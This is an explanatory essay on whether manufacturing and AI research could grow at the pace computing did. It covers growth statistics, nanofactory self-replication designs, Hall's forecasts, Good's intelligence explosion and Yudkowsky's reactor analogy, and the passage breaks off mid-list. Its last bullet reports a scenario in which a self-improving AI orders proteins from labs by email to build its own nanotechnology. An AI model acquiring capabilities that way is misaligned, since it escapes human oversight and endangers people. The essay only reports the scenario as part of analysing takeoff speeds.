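# Could manufacturing and intellectual work grow as fast as computing did, and what would that mean for self-improving AI?

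## The question and the growth of computing and networking

The fastest-growing national economies have doubled in size about once a decade, while the power of computers has doubled every year or two for most of the time since the 1940s. Manufacturing and intellectual work have mostly grown at the slower pace, and engineers, economists and AI researchers have argued for decades over whether they must. The argument that they could grow faster rests on two technologies: factories that could quickly build more factories, and artificial intelligence (AI) that could do the research needed for better AI.

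The question took its present form in *Foresight 2010*, the Foresight Institute's announcement of a symposium on molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence. The institute is a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Molecular manufacturing, an older name for atomically precise manufacturing, means building objects by guiding molecules to chosen places under programmed control. Artificial general intelligence is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The institute wrote that economies had grown by up to 7 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution, while computing capability had grown by up to 70 percent a year. It asked speakers to examine how manufacturing and intellectual work might reach the faster rate, and what would happen if they did.

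In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) had already made this comparison. He noted that consumption per person doubled about every 35 years and computing power about every two, and asked what it would take for a technology to make the whole economy grow as fast as computing power.

Compounding makes the gap between 7 and 70 percent much larger than it looks. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is 10.2 years at 7 percent and 1.3 years at 70 percent. A factory that makes 1,000 cars a day would make about 2,000 a day after ten years of 7 percent growth, and about 200,000 after ten years of 70 percent growth. After 25 years, the slower factory's output would have grown a little more than fivefold and the faster one's more than 500,000-fold, though the faster one would presumably have run out of steel and drivers by then.

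### What the two rates measure

Economic growth is the rise in gross domestic product, the inflation-adjusted market value of everything a country produces in a year. Computing capability, by contrast, is a count of operations, either per dollar spent or across all the machines in use. A trillionfold rise in operations per dollar does not make anyone a trillion times richer, because people value each additional operation less as operations become cheaper.

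Faster growth in manufacturing could mean that the cost of making a given object falls faster or that the total quantity of goods rises faster. If a dollar bought 70 percent more goods each year, prices would drop by about 41 percent a year. The total quantity also depends on what people want and on how much land, ore and energy they can get, so someone could expect costs to fall that fast and still doubt that output would keep pace. Growth in intellectual work is even harder to measure because it has no agreed unit.

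The Commission on Growth and Development's *The Growth Report* (2008) found 13 economies that had grown by an average of at least 7 percent a year for 25 years or more since 1950, including Japan, South Korea, China and Botswana. No economy had done this before 1950. The commission attributed their growth to catching up with richer countries. They could import technology and know-how that richer countries had already paid to invent, sell into a large world market, and move underemployed farm workers into more productive jobs. A country already at the technological frontier can't grow this way, and neither can the world as a whole.

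Economies have also grown faster than 7 percent a year over shorter periods. Werker (2012) found 33 eight-year spells in national data from 1960 to 2010 in which an economy grew by at least 10 percent a year.

The world economy starts from a lower growth rate. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that studied possible explosive growth, described world growth of 20 to 30 percent a year as roughly ten times the current rate, which puts the current rate at 2 or 3 percent. Going from there to 70 percent would be a bigger jump than the symposium's numbers imply.

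### How computing improved

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) provides the longest record of computing speeds. Nordhaus, an economist, collected prices and speeds for some 250 devices and compared each with a person working by hand, who can add two five-digit numbers in about seven seconds. In 1909 the Burroughs company advertised that a clerk using its adding machine could do nine minutes of paper calculation in a minute and a half. From manual calculation to the 1940s, computing improved by around 3 percent a year, which Nordhaus thought was probably close to the average for the whole economy.

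Statistical tests put the break in this trend at 1944, give or take a few years, when electrical relays and vacuum tubes were replacing gears. A dollar bought about 45 percent more computing each year from 1945 to 1980, and about 90 percent more each year from then until 2006 (the cost of a computation fell at logarithmic rates of 37 and 64 percent a year). By 2006, computation was about 73 trillion times cheaper, relative to wages, than it had been by hand.

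This history bears on the symposium's question because computing is a clear case of an activity that moved from the economy's pace to a much faster one. It grew at an ordinary 3 percent a year until engineers found a new physical basis for it. The 70 percent figure is fair for good decades but somewhat high for the whole period. Progress slowed to about 24 percent a year between 1975 and 1985, for reasons Nordhaus could not settle. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), an earlier version of the study, estimates that computer power grew by an average of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001.

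From the 1960s on, the gains came mainly from the integrated circuit, a single piece of silicon that carries many transistors (tiny electrical switches) and the wiring between them. As Moore (1965) explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package, so each component costs less. But a bigger and denser circuit is also more likely to contain a fault, and past some point the cost of discarded chips exceeds the savings. So at any given time, a certain number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. In 1965 that number was about 50. Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild, saw that it had been doubling every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

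The pattern became Moore's law, now usually stated as a doubling of transistors per chip every 18 to 24 months. That is 41 to 59 percent a year, so the symposium's 70 percent was a little faster than the law it cited. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) puts a current AI processor at 336 billion transistors, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports that these are split between two pieces of silicon, or 168 billion on each. Growing from Moore's 50 to 168 billion over six decades takes between 31 and 32 doublings, or roughly one every 23 months.

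Smaller transistors were also faster. Moore pointed out that shrinking a circuit let it run at higher speed for the same power per unit of area. The engineer Robert Dennard later worked this out as a set of rules. For about three decades, each round of shrinking gave chip makers more transistors, cheaper transistors, and a higher clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes each second), so old programs ran faster on new machines without being rewritten.

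Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, describe how limits on power and heat stalled clock speeds from about 2006. Very small transistors leak current, and power use stopped falling in step with transistor size. Manufacturers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip, which helps only with work that can be divided into parts that run at the same time. If 1 percent of a program has to run in sequence, adding cores can't make it more than 100 times faster.

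In the test scores Coyle and Hampton examined, the time a processor needed for a single task fell more slowly after about 2005, while the number of tasks it could finish in a given time kept to its old trend until about 2015. Performance per processor rose about a hundredfold after 2000, or a little over 20 percent a year. The cost of computing fell faster than that increase would suggest, because buyers moved to other kinds of chips and to rented cloud machines. Coyle and Hampton estimate that the cost began to fall more slowly only in the mid-2010s.

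Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports an analysis by Milind Shah of Google, who found that the cost per transistor also stopped falling, starting with the generation of chips that entered mass production in 2012. Newer chips cost more because they hold more transistors.

Even so, the chips that run AI are still improving quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that their performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, with a range of 36 to 66 percent. The estimate is a weighted average over all the chips sold each quarter, in constant dollars. Performance per dollar barely changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest supplier. A leading Nvidia chip of 2025 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its 2016 counterpart,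 which is also about 49 percent a year. Since transistor costs are flat, much of this improvement must come from designs that suit the arithmetic of AI. Some of the movement may also reflect changes in Nvidia's profit margin, because the calculation uses the prices buyers pay.

Even in the branch of computing that is now improving fastest, performance per dollar grows a little less than 70 percent a year. Total computing power grows much faster. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is rising 2.5-fold a year, and the computing used to train a leading language model has risen fivefold a year since 2020. Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, so the computing bought with each dollar has grown only about 1.4-fold a year. Companies can sustain that pace only while their budgets keep multiplying.

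### How networks grew

Communication had a similar boom. An optical fibre carries data as pulses of light, and engineers raised its capacity by sending many colours down the same strand, each with its own stream of data, and by packing more bits into each pulse. Much of the improvement is in the equipment at the two ends, so an operator can often upgrade a cable already on the sea floor. The cables still need ships and heavy spending. In *State of the Network 2026*, TeleGeography, a research firm that surveys network operators, projects more than $14 billion of investment in submarine cables through 2027. Brodsky (2026) explains in *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps* that as operators add fibre and equipment, the fixed costs spread over more data and each packet becomes cheaper to carry.

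Networks also made copying almost free. A second car costs nearly as much as the first because it needs its own steel and assembly time. A second copy of a program takes only a little electricity and bandwidth, and the sender keeps the original. An improvement in software can reach a billion machines in days. No factory today can copy or upgrade physical goods nearly this easily, and much of the nanofactory's appeal is that it would narrow the gap.

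But network growth has slowed a great deal. Cablefax, a trade publication, citing TeleGeography's figures, reported that growth in international internet capacity fell from 68 percent in 2008 to 40 percent in 2012, when the total was 77 terabits (trillion bits) per second. Growth was 28 percent in 2022 and, Brodsky reports, 23 percent in 2026. The total is now 2,259 terabits per second, a 29-fold increase in 14 years. Growth of 70 percent a year would have produced about a 1,700-fold increase.

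Traffic growth also slowed. Traffic grew 47 percent in the first year of the pandemic and 29 percent in 2022, according to Data Centre Solutions' *Global Internet bandwidth rose by 28% in 2022, nearing 1 Pbps*, and its growth has averaged 24 percent since. Growth was slower at DE-CIX, a company that runs exchanges where networks swap data. Salmon (2026), in *DE-CIX traffic hits 79 exabytes as AI & sport surge*, reports that its traffic grew 16 percent overall in 2025 and 6 percent in Frankfurt.

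Part of this slowdown comes from large content companies, which send a rising share of their data over private networks and keep copies of popular files close to customers, so that fewer requests cross a border. But growth in demand for international bandwidth of all kinds has also slowed, from 45 percent in 2020 to 29 percent in 2024 (Mauldin 2025, *International Bandwidth Demand Surpasses 6.4 Pbps*). A shortage of capacity is probably not the cause, since the average international link in 2022 was 26 percent full, and less than half full even at peak times. Operators keep some capacity in reserve, but the simpler explanation is that people's demand for data began to grow more slowly.

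AI could change that, but the operators Brodsky interviewed have seen no great surge from it so far. AI traffic on fixed networks grew by about 90 percent in 2025, but from a very small base. TeleGeography's *Connecting the AI Revolution* forecasts that used bandwidth will grow 24 percent a year through 2035.

The table sets these rates beside the symposium's two, with the doubling time and the ten-year increase that each would produce if it held.

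| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time | Increase over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World economy today (Open Philanthropy) | 2–3% | 23–35 years | 1.2 to 1.3 times |
| Fastest sustained national growth (Commission on Growth and Development) | 7% | 10.2 years | 2 times |
| International internet bandwidth, 2022–2026 (Brodsky) | 23% | 3.3 years | 8 times |
| Computing per dollar, 1945–1980 (Nordhaus) | 45% | 1.9 years | 40 times |
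| AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 49% | 1.7 years | 54 times |
| The symposium's rate for computing (Foresight Institute) | 70% | 1.3 years | 200 times |
| Computing per dollar, 1980–2006 (Nordhaus) | 90% | 1.1 years | 600 times |

### Feedback loops, nanofactories and self-improving AI

The symposium's organisers thought manufacturing and intellectual work could move up this table through feedback loops, processes whose output makes the process itself faster or larger. Examples range in scale from a machine shop that makes parts for its own machines to a national economy, which puts part of each year's output into new factories and tools. The Foresight Institute therefore saw nothing new in exponential growth itself and considered the size of the exponent the open question.

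The rate of exponential growth depends mostly on the generation time, which is how long one full turn of the loop takes. Suppose a group of machines puts its entire output into copying itself. To grow by 70 percent a year, it must finish a complete second set, including whatever the set needs to run, in about 16 months. If the copy takes ten years, the group grows by 7 percent a year. The engineer J. Storrs Hall uses the word autogeny for a system's ability to produce more or better systems of its own kind.

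A nanofactory is a proposed machine that would use atomically precise manufacturing to make large products, including more nanofactories. This would shorten the time needed to expand manufacturing capacity. Nobody has built one, but some designs would fit on a desk. In *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, Freitas asks whether household models would cause inflation, deflation or neither. A rapid, accelerating rise in physical production, whether from nanofactories or ordinary robots, would be an industrial explosion.

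Self-improving AI is AI that does a growing share of the research that produces its successors. This process works through ideas and software, and it benefits from the fact that both can be copied at almost no cost. Once a laboratory has trained a better AI researcher, it can run as many copies as it has chips for. Each generation still needs experiments and a training run, which take time and hardware. If every generation arrived sooner than the last, or brought a bigger improvement, the growth rate would rise. A rapid, accelerating rise in AI ability of this kind is usually called an intelligence explosion.

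People who have thought about the symposium's question have come to four main answers:

- Both manufacturing and intellectual work will take off, because machines will build machines. On this view the slow pace of the economy reflects the long generation time of today's factories and workers, and engineers can shorten it.
- AI will speed up first and factories will follow. Software needs no mines or building permits, so the intelligence explosion comes early, and the new AI systems then design and run the industrial one.
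- The whole economy sets the pace. However fast some tasks become, output still depends on the tasks that remain slow, and total growth stays much closer to its historical rate.
- Computing was an exception. Transistors kept getting better as they got smaller, and most technologies have nothing comparable to shrink.

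## The view that both will take off because machines will build machines

The engineers who expect manufacturing and intellectual work to take off together have mostly worked on manufacturing. K. Eric Drexler popularized molecular manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and set out its physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas studied its chemistry and the design of machines that copy themselves. Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, drew up one of the most complete plans for a nanofactory. Hall connected this work to AI by arguing that both fields lacked autogeny.

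### Autogeny and take-off

The Foresight Institute's *Autogenous or autopoietic?* explains that Hall based the term "autogenous" on half of an idea from biology. An animal makes its own parts and constantly replaces them. An autogenous machine can make its parts and assemble them into another machine, but it doesn't necessarily renew itself, and someone has to fix it when it breaks. Hall thought this weaker ability was enough for the early stages of engineering.

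Most useful products don't help anyone build better tools. Hall's essay for the institute's members, *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*, gives the example of satellite navigation, which would have astonished the AI researchers of the 1960s but doesn't help anyone build the next AI device. Dense memory chips are just as little help in building a machine that repairs cells. Hall thought both fields had drifted toward products like these and away from tools that make better tools.

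In the slides *Roadmaps to Nanotech and AGI*, Hall marked two points in the history of a technology. At the technical take-off point, someone builds a version that does the essential thing, even if crudely, which proves the concept and attracts money. At the economic take-off point, the technology starts to change how people live and work.

| Technology | Technical take-off point | Economic take-off point |
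|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's engine, machine tools, high pressure | Railways, steamships, factories |
| Aviation | The Wright brothers' control of flight by warping the wings | Airmail, fighter aircraft, passenger service |
| Computers | Programs stored in memory as data | Databases, accounting, engineering by computer |
| Nanotechnology | Molecular machine tools | Nanofactories, cheap and very strong materials |
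| AI | Self-improving software | Trainable AI, useful robots, self-driving cars, natural-language interfaces |

Aviation is an odd member of this list, since aeroplanes don't build aeroplanes. It shows that a technology can matter a great deal without autogeny. Hall claimed that autogeny is the key for many technologies, and that once it took hold in manufacturing and intellectual work, almost everything would start to change at the pace of Moore's law.

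On the AI side, many researchers had concluded that unlimited self-improvement was a fallacy, because programs such as Eurisko, a learning system of the early 1980s, started well and then stalled. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, pointed to the scientific community as a counterexample. Individual scientists grow old and set in their ways, but science as a whole keeps finding better ideas, with no apparent limit. Anyone who can build one machine with human-level intelligence can build a community of them. Hall concluded that unlimited feedback would need many AIs at the level of research scientists, so take-off would come more slowly than some writers feared.

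### From feedstock to a second factory

Material moves through Drexler's and Phoenix's designs in much the same order, though the details differ. It starts as a simple feedstock. *What is a Nanofactory?*, from the Nanofactory Collaboration that Freitas and Merkle started, lists natural gas, propane or acetylene, perhaps with small amounts of other elements. The factory also needs electricity and a way to get rid of heat. At the intake of Drexler's version, molecular sorting devices pick out the right molecules and orient them correctly.

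Molecular tools then do the chemistry, in a process called mechanosynthesis. Each tool has a tip that carries an atom or a small group of atoms. A mechanism presses the tip against a chosen spot on the workpiece, the atoms bond there, and the factory reloads the empty tip. Chemists dispute whether this could ever work reliably at speed, and experiments in 2025 and 2026 have begun to test it. Drexler proposed two kinds of machine for mechanosynthesis. A mill is like an assembly line on which each station rapidly repeats a single reaction. A manipulator arm is slower, but a program can send it anywhere within reach.

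The parts then have to be joined into something large enough to use. A single device placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to make one gram. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) therefore proposes about 130,000 trillion small fabricators working at once. Each builds one cube 200 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, containing up to 1.4 billion atoms. Tiny robots press eight cubes together to make one twice as wide, larger robots join eight of those, and so on. After nineteen rounds, the cube is 10.5 centimetres wide.

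A factory that copies itself has to make something its own size, but a product normally has to fit inside the machine that makes it. Phoenix's factory would make its copy folded into about 3.5 litres, and the copy would then unfold to full size. Hall's design in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* instead uses one kind of machine to make rigid parts smaller than itself and another, which can reach beyond its own body, to assemble them.

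Phoenix's finished factory would be a mostly empty box, a little under a metre wide and about 40 centimetres deep, weighing 9.4 kilograms. It would make 4 kilograms of product every three hours. Building a copy of itself would take three or four of these cycles, including one allowed for replacing blocks damaged by background radiation. Growing the first full-sized factory from a single fabricator would take 250 to 300 cycles, or about 40 days, if every design along the way worked the first time.

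Phoenix called the three-hour figure "plausible, though not defensible". It comes from Merkle's calculations for an assembler that nobody has built, and the paper assumes that a working fabricator already exists.

The other published estimates are also calculations. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes Drexler's 1992 design as a one-kilogram desktop system that could make its own mass in about an hour. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), Drexler estimated that a metre-scale nanofactory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds. Molecules moving at 10 centimetres a second, one nanometre apart, would allow a single device to carry out 100 million reactions a second, which Drexler reduced to one million to allow for other factors.

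Hall's paper gives a formula for the copying time. If a machine takes s elementary operations to build, and has n working units that each perform a operations a second, then one generation takes

g = s / (n × a)

seconds. Adding a second arm doubles n, but if it also doubles the complexity of the machine, s doubles too and nothing has changed. Specialised units do help, because they are simpler and faster than a general-purpose arm. Hall worked out two extreme cases. A single programmable arm of 10 million atoms, taking 10,000 steps to place each one at a million steps a second, needs 28 hours to copy itself. A set of about 100 specialised mills, 200,000 times larger, needs two milliseconds.

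| Proposed system | Mass | Output | Time to copy itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single arm (Hall) | 10 million atoms | 100 atoms a second | 28 hours |
| Full-sized nanofactory (Phoenix) | 9.4 kg | 4 kg every 3 hours | 9–12 hours |
| Household nanofactory (Freitas) | 10 kg | 1 kg an hour | About 10 hours |
| Desktop factory of 1992 (Freitas and Merkle) | 1 kg | 1 kg an hour | 1 hour |
| Metre-scale nanofactory (Open Philanthropy) | – | – | 17 minutes |
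| Set of specialised mills (Hall) | 2 trillion atoms | 1,000 trillion atoms a second | 2 milliseconds |

The time for Freitas's machine is its mass divided by its output. The wide spread in the table shows how little anyone knows about the speed of the basic operation. Hall's simple arm places 100 atoms a second. Freitas and Merkle say Drexler's arm, which is similar in size, can place a million a second, so it would handle its own mass in four seconds.

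### Why smaller machines would be faster

These short copying times depend on a scaling argument. If a robot arm is made ten times smaller in every direction, its tip can still move at the same speed, because the stress from that motion depends on the speed and the material's density, not on the arm's size. The tip has a tenth as far to travel, so the arm can make ten times as many moves a second. If the parts it handles are also ten times smaller, the arm and the parts each have a thousandth of their former mass, and each move still shifts the same fraction of the arm's mass. The small arm therefore moves its own mass in parts ten times as fast.

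An arm of length L with tip speed v makes about v/L moves a second. The masses of the arm and its load both vary as L³, so they cancel, and output per unit of machine mass varies as v/L. Drexler made the same point in a 2003 debate with the chemist Richard Smalley, which Freitas and Merkle quote. He argued that moving parts a million times smaller work a million times as often, so a factory full of them produces a million times as much for its mass.

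The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology has used a much steeper rule, in which a tool ten times smaller is 10,000 times as productive for its mass. That follows only if both tools add the same amount of material at each stroke. The rule is fair for comparing two tools that place single atoms, but poor for comparing a nanofactory with a car plant, where robots lift whole doors.

Existing methods for making very small things show the opposite trend, slowing down as the features shrink. Physics Today (2014) describes Tennant's law, which holds approximately across many techniques. The area a machine can pattern in an hour is proportional to the fifth power of the feature size, so patterning the same area with features ten times smaller takes 100,000 times as long. This is consistent with the scaling argument, because these machines stay large while their work gets smaller. Drexler and Phoenix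 would shrink the machines as well and run huge numbers of them in parallel. But the only practical way to get 130,000 trillion fabricators is for fabricators to make them, so a nanofactory's speed depends on self-copying from the start.

The argument is also weakest at the first step, where a machine of perhaps a billion atoms has to handle atoms one or a few at a time. Freitas and Merkle acknowledge that in Drexler's design the parts match the machinery in size except at the earliest stages. In Phoenix's factory, this first step takes nearly all the time. Moving the blocks through all nineteen rounds of assembly takes a few seconds, but filling a 200-nanometre cube takes three hours, even at about 130,000 atoms a second without a break. If a fabricator could place only 130 atoms a second, a cycle would take four months.

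Another check is to compare Phoenix's estimate with how fast living things reproduce. Freitas and Merkle plotted copying time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, most of which were only proposals. The trend line is t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^¼, with t in seconds and M in kilograms. It gives roughly an hour for a bacterium and about a year for anything with the mass of Phoenix's factory, which is 700 to 1,000 times longer than Phoenix's estimate. Freitas and Merkle thought that nanotechnological systems might copy themselves 10 to 100 times faster than living things of the same size, but would use more power.

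An animal, like a nanofactory, is made of trillions of microscopic units that could each copy themselves quickly on their own. One explanation for the slow growth of large animals is that energy and materials have to reach every cell through branching networks. A nanofactory would need supply networks too, though its designers could choose faster ones than blood vessels.

### Daily copies and the need for closure

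If a nanofactory copies itself once a day and every copy does the same, there would be two factories after one day, four after two days, 1,024 after ten and 1,048,576 after 20. At 10 kilograms each, they would together weigh about 10,000 tonnes after 20 days and about 11 billion tonnes after 40.

The symposium's 70 percent a year requires much less than this. Factories that took a year to copy themselves would grow by 100 percent a year, so Phoenix's estimate of the copying time could be several hundred times too short without affecting the conclusion. This makes some of the criticism less important. The blogger selenite0, for instance, thought Phoenix's basic design could work but would need a lot of supporting infrastructure, and so could not duplicate itself at anything like the speed in the paper.

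Freitas and Merkle estimate that a modern industrial park or machine shop could already reproduce itself in months to a year, yet manufacturing doesn't double every year. One reason is that people use most of what factories make for other things than building more factories. Another is that a machine shop has to get its steel, electricity, microchips and machinists from elsewhere.

Engineers call the missing property closure. A system has full closure if it can supply everything that goes into a copy of itself. Freitas and Merkle divide the requirement into matter, energy and information, where information covers the control of the whole process. A 1980 NASA study of a self-copying factory on the Moon added three practical tests for the parts: whether the factory can make every kind, make enough of them, and make them fast enough. Preliminary studies of manufacturing in space put achievable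 closure at 90 to 96 percent. Designers call the remainder "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that the human body needs but can't make.

Even a small share of parts that the machines can't make themselves can limit how fast they multiply. Suppose 1 percent of a nanofactory's parts are chips from an ordinary supplier. The supplier can equip a million new factories in the first year, and its output grows by 7 percent a year. If each factory copies itself daily, the factories use up a year's supply by about day 20. After that, their number can grow only as fast as chips arrive, by a million in the first year, 1.07 million in the second, and so on. After ten years there are about 15 million factories, and their number is growing by about 14 percent a year, a rate that is still falling toward 7 percent.

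Better closure does little to change this. If designers cut the outside share from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the same supply of chips will equip ten times as many factories. That is only a little more than three doublings, so the fast phase lasts about three days longer. For the fast phase to continue, the outside share has to reach zero or the supplier has to start growing faster too. A supplier with millions of nanofactories for customers would certainly try to grow faster, and could use their products to expand. Its growth would then be limited by whatever the nanofactories couldn't make for it.

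Microchips are the standard example of a vitamin part, because it takes tons of equipment to make a few ounces of them. The engineer Ellery has proposed avoiding microchips by printing electric motors and vacuum tubes, and building the computers out of the tubes. Phoenix's factory would make its own tiny mechanical computers from the same diamond blocks as everything else. Freitas and Merkle suggest that a factory that builds entirely with carbon and hydrogen could need only acetylene and one other kind of molecule as inputs. If the chemistry works, this is the strongest reason to expect more from nanofactories than from ordinary robots, because there are far fewer inputs they could run short of.

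The factories would still need energy. Phoenix's factory would use about 200 kilowatts, so the million factories on day 20 would need about 200 gigawatts, the output of some 200 large nuclear reactors. The Foresight Institute's *From Feynman to Nanofactories* predicts that cheap solar cells made by the nanofactories will meet the demand.

By a rough calculation, including the power supply lengthens the doubling time from half a day to about four months. If solar panels deliver 50 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, and have a mass of one kilogram per square metre, each factory needs 4,000 square metres of panels, with a mass of four tonnes. At 4 kilograms every three hours, a factory takes about four months to make a set for its copy. That is still only about a quarter of the 16 months the symposium's rate requires, though a million such factories would cover 4,000 square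 kilometres with panels.

Hall's paper uses a looser standard, counting a system as self-replicating if units within it make all of its working units, even when the raw materials, energy and control come from outside. This makes sense for designing a factory, but for predicting growth it leaves out the inputs most likely to run short. The world economy meets the stricter standard, since it makes all its own machinery, but it still takes decades to double.

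### What AI and nanotechnology would do for each other

In a diagram in Hall's slides, AI would supply nanotechnology with design and control, and nanotechnology would supply AI with computers, sensors and effectors (hands and other devices that act on the world).

Hall's paper on self-copying factories illustrates the value of design with an example in which engineers have one working arm and want the much faster set of mills. If the arm built the mills directly, it would take more than 600 years. If it first copied itself for 17 generations, the resulting 131,072 arms could finish the mills in another 42 hours, for a total of about three weeks. A chain of intermediate designs, each 5.8 times as complex as the last but twice as quick to copy, would take not much longer than a week, no matter how many designs it contained. However, Hall pointed out that the engineers would need all the designs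 at practically the same time. Once the machines can copy themselves this fast, nearly all the delay comes from design work.

This probably explains why Hall expected manufacturing to advance at the pace of Moore's law, although the copying times would allow it to advance far faster. If factories take hours to build, progress depends on how quickly someone can invent a better one. The Foresight Institute hoped that machines would eventually design new products thousands of times faster than teams of human engineers, and that nanofactories would make computers thousands of times more powerful and cheaper. It called the two fields "mutually accelerating".

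Drexler also estimated that atomically precise manufacturing could produce billions of processors, each a few cubic microns in volume (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre) and using less than a microwatt. He estimated that this could cut the power needed for a given computation roughly a millionfold. In a 2006 essay, Hall considered what such computers would mean for AI. Designers have already started on the components. *Design Of A Molecular Field Effect Transistor (mFET)* (Merkle, Freitas and Allis, 2025) specifies a transistor made of 7,694 atoms.

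So far, the two loops have helped each other less than the diagram suggests. According to Drexler, nanosystems made of hard materials are simple to design, but nobody can yet fabricate them. If he is right, even a brilliant automated designer wouldn't remove the current obstacle, although AI might still help by running the experiments. Ordinary design software has also existed for a long time. In the Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, Hall recalls writing a program in the 1990s that designed microprocessors, and notes that people were already beginning to call such programs design automation rather than AI. AI, meanwhile, has advanced on chips from conventional factories. The two loops could still reinforce each other strongly once both are running.

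### How Hall's forecasts turned out

In the essay for the Foresight Institute's members, Hall expected the loop to close in AI "sometime in the next decade" and in nanotechnology in the decade after that. The essay is undated, but it mentions a conference series on artificial general intelligence that was entering its second year. The first of those conferences was in 2008, according to Hall's *Curriculum Vitae*, so Hall probably wrote the essay that December. The forecast would then cover 2009 to 2018 for AI and 2019 to 2028 for nanotechnology.

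The AI forecast was too early, but not by much. At the end of 2018, AI systems contributed little to the research behind their successors, but now they write much of the code. Whether that counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition, and *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects several. One from 2007 requires an AI designed to understand and modify itself. Hall's satellite-navigation example sets a much easier test, which a product passes if having it helps anyone build the next one. Today's AI passes that test. The standard in Hall's 2007 paper, a community of AI scientists that can improve itself without limit, is much harder to meet, and people still direct most of the research.

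Hall was less accurate about the order of events. The slides put self-improving software before natural-language interfaces and self-driving cars, which in fact reached the public while people were still doing nearly all AI research. The 2007 paper predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but programming was one of the first skilled jobs that AI learned to do well.

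Hall also expected the 2010s to be a decade of experimentation with desktop fabricators, as the 1980s had been for personal computers, with a fairly straightforward path from there to nanofactories. The experimentation did happen, as cheap 3D printers spread to homes, schools and workshops, and hobbyists printed many of the plastic parts for more printers. But the motors, heaters and chips still came from ordinary suppliers, so these machines never got close to closure. The path to nanofactories didn't appear either, since engineers learn very little about placing atoms from melting plastic through a nozzle.

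The nanotechnology forecast has about two years left. Drexler said in 2015 that nanofactories were unlikely within ten years, though a well-organised and focused effort might manage it. The work has attracted little money. Experiments on mechanosynthesis that began in 2008 received $3 million over five years, and a private company, CBN Nano Technologies, later took up the work. The Nanofactory Collaboration valued the time and equipment its members donated at about $200,000 a year from 2001 to 2007 and $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010, and thought that $1 million to $5 million a year would have been ideal. Freitas and Merkle's *Nanofactory Roadmap* lists a proposal for a full development programme that dates from 2008 but came out only in 2025. Because funding was so low, the slow progress is only weak evidence that nanofactories are impossible, although the low funding suggests that most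 research funders didn't find the case convincing.

Laboratory work has recently picked up. Future Timeline (2026) describes experiments in programmable atom-by-atom fabrication at 4 degrees above absolute zero. For Hall's date to hold, researchers would have until the end of 2028 to go from these experiments to a molecular tool that can make more molecular tools.

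## The view that AI will speed up first and factories will follow

Hall thought AI and molecular manufacturing would take off within about a decade of each other, through separate lines of work. Other writers expect AI to take off first and then to design and run the factories.

### Good's argument and the first reactor

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In a 1965 paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, making the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make."

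The argument leaves out how much better each machine would be than the last and how long it would take to arrive. Each machine could design a better one without causing an intelligence explosion. For example, if the first redesign adds 10 points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the problem as one about returns on investment. An AI can use its thinking to improve its algorithms or to get faster or larger computers, and the question is how much additional thinking it gains as a result.

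Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor as a simple example of reinvestment, not as evidence about AI. Enrico Fermi's team started up the reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, in Chicago in December 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting uranium atoms. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In that first run k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The rise was this slow because 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products. The prompt neutrons, which are released immediately when an atom splits, gave a k of only 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

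An AI can use an improvement almost at once if it rewrites its own software or rents existing computers, but it has to wait years if each improvement needs a new chip factory. So the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on how much of the self-improvement loop can run without new hardware, as well as on whether the returns to each improvement are large enough.

Yudkowsky described what might happen at different values of k:

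- Well below 1, the process fizzles. For many problems, each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing, so an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gains only about log w. A million units of work would gain about 14, and reinvesting those 14 would add roughly 0.00001.
- Slightly above 1, AI behaves like the world economy, which has reinvested its output for centuries and grown at a fairly steady exponential rate. Growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, with whom he had debated the subject.
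- Far above 1 on the fast returns alone, a single AI improves itself very quickly. It then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, uses the proteins to build molecular factories, and has its own nanotechnology soon afterwards.

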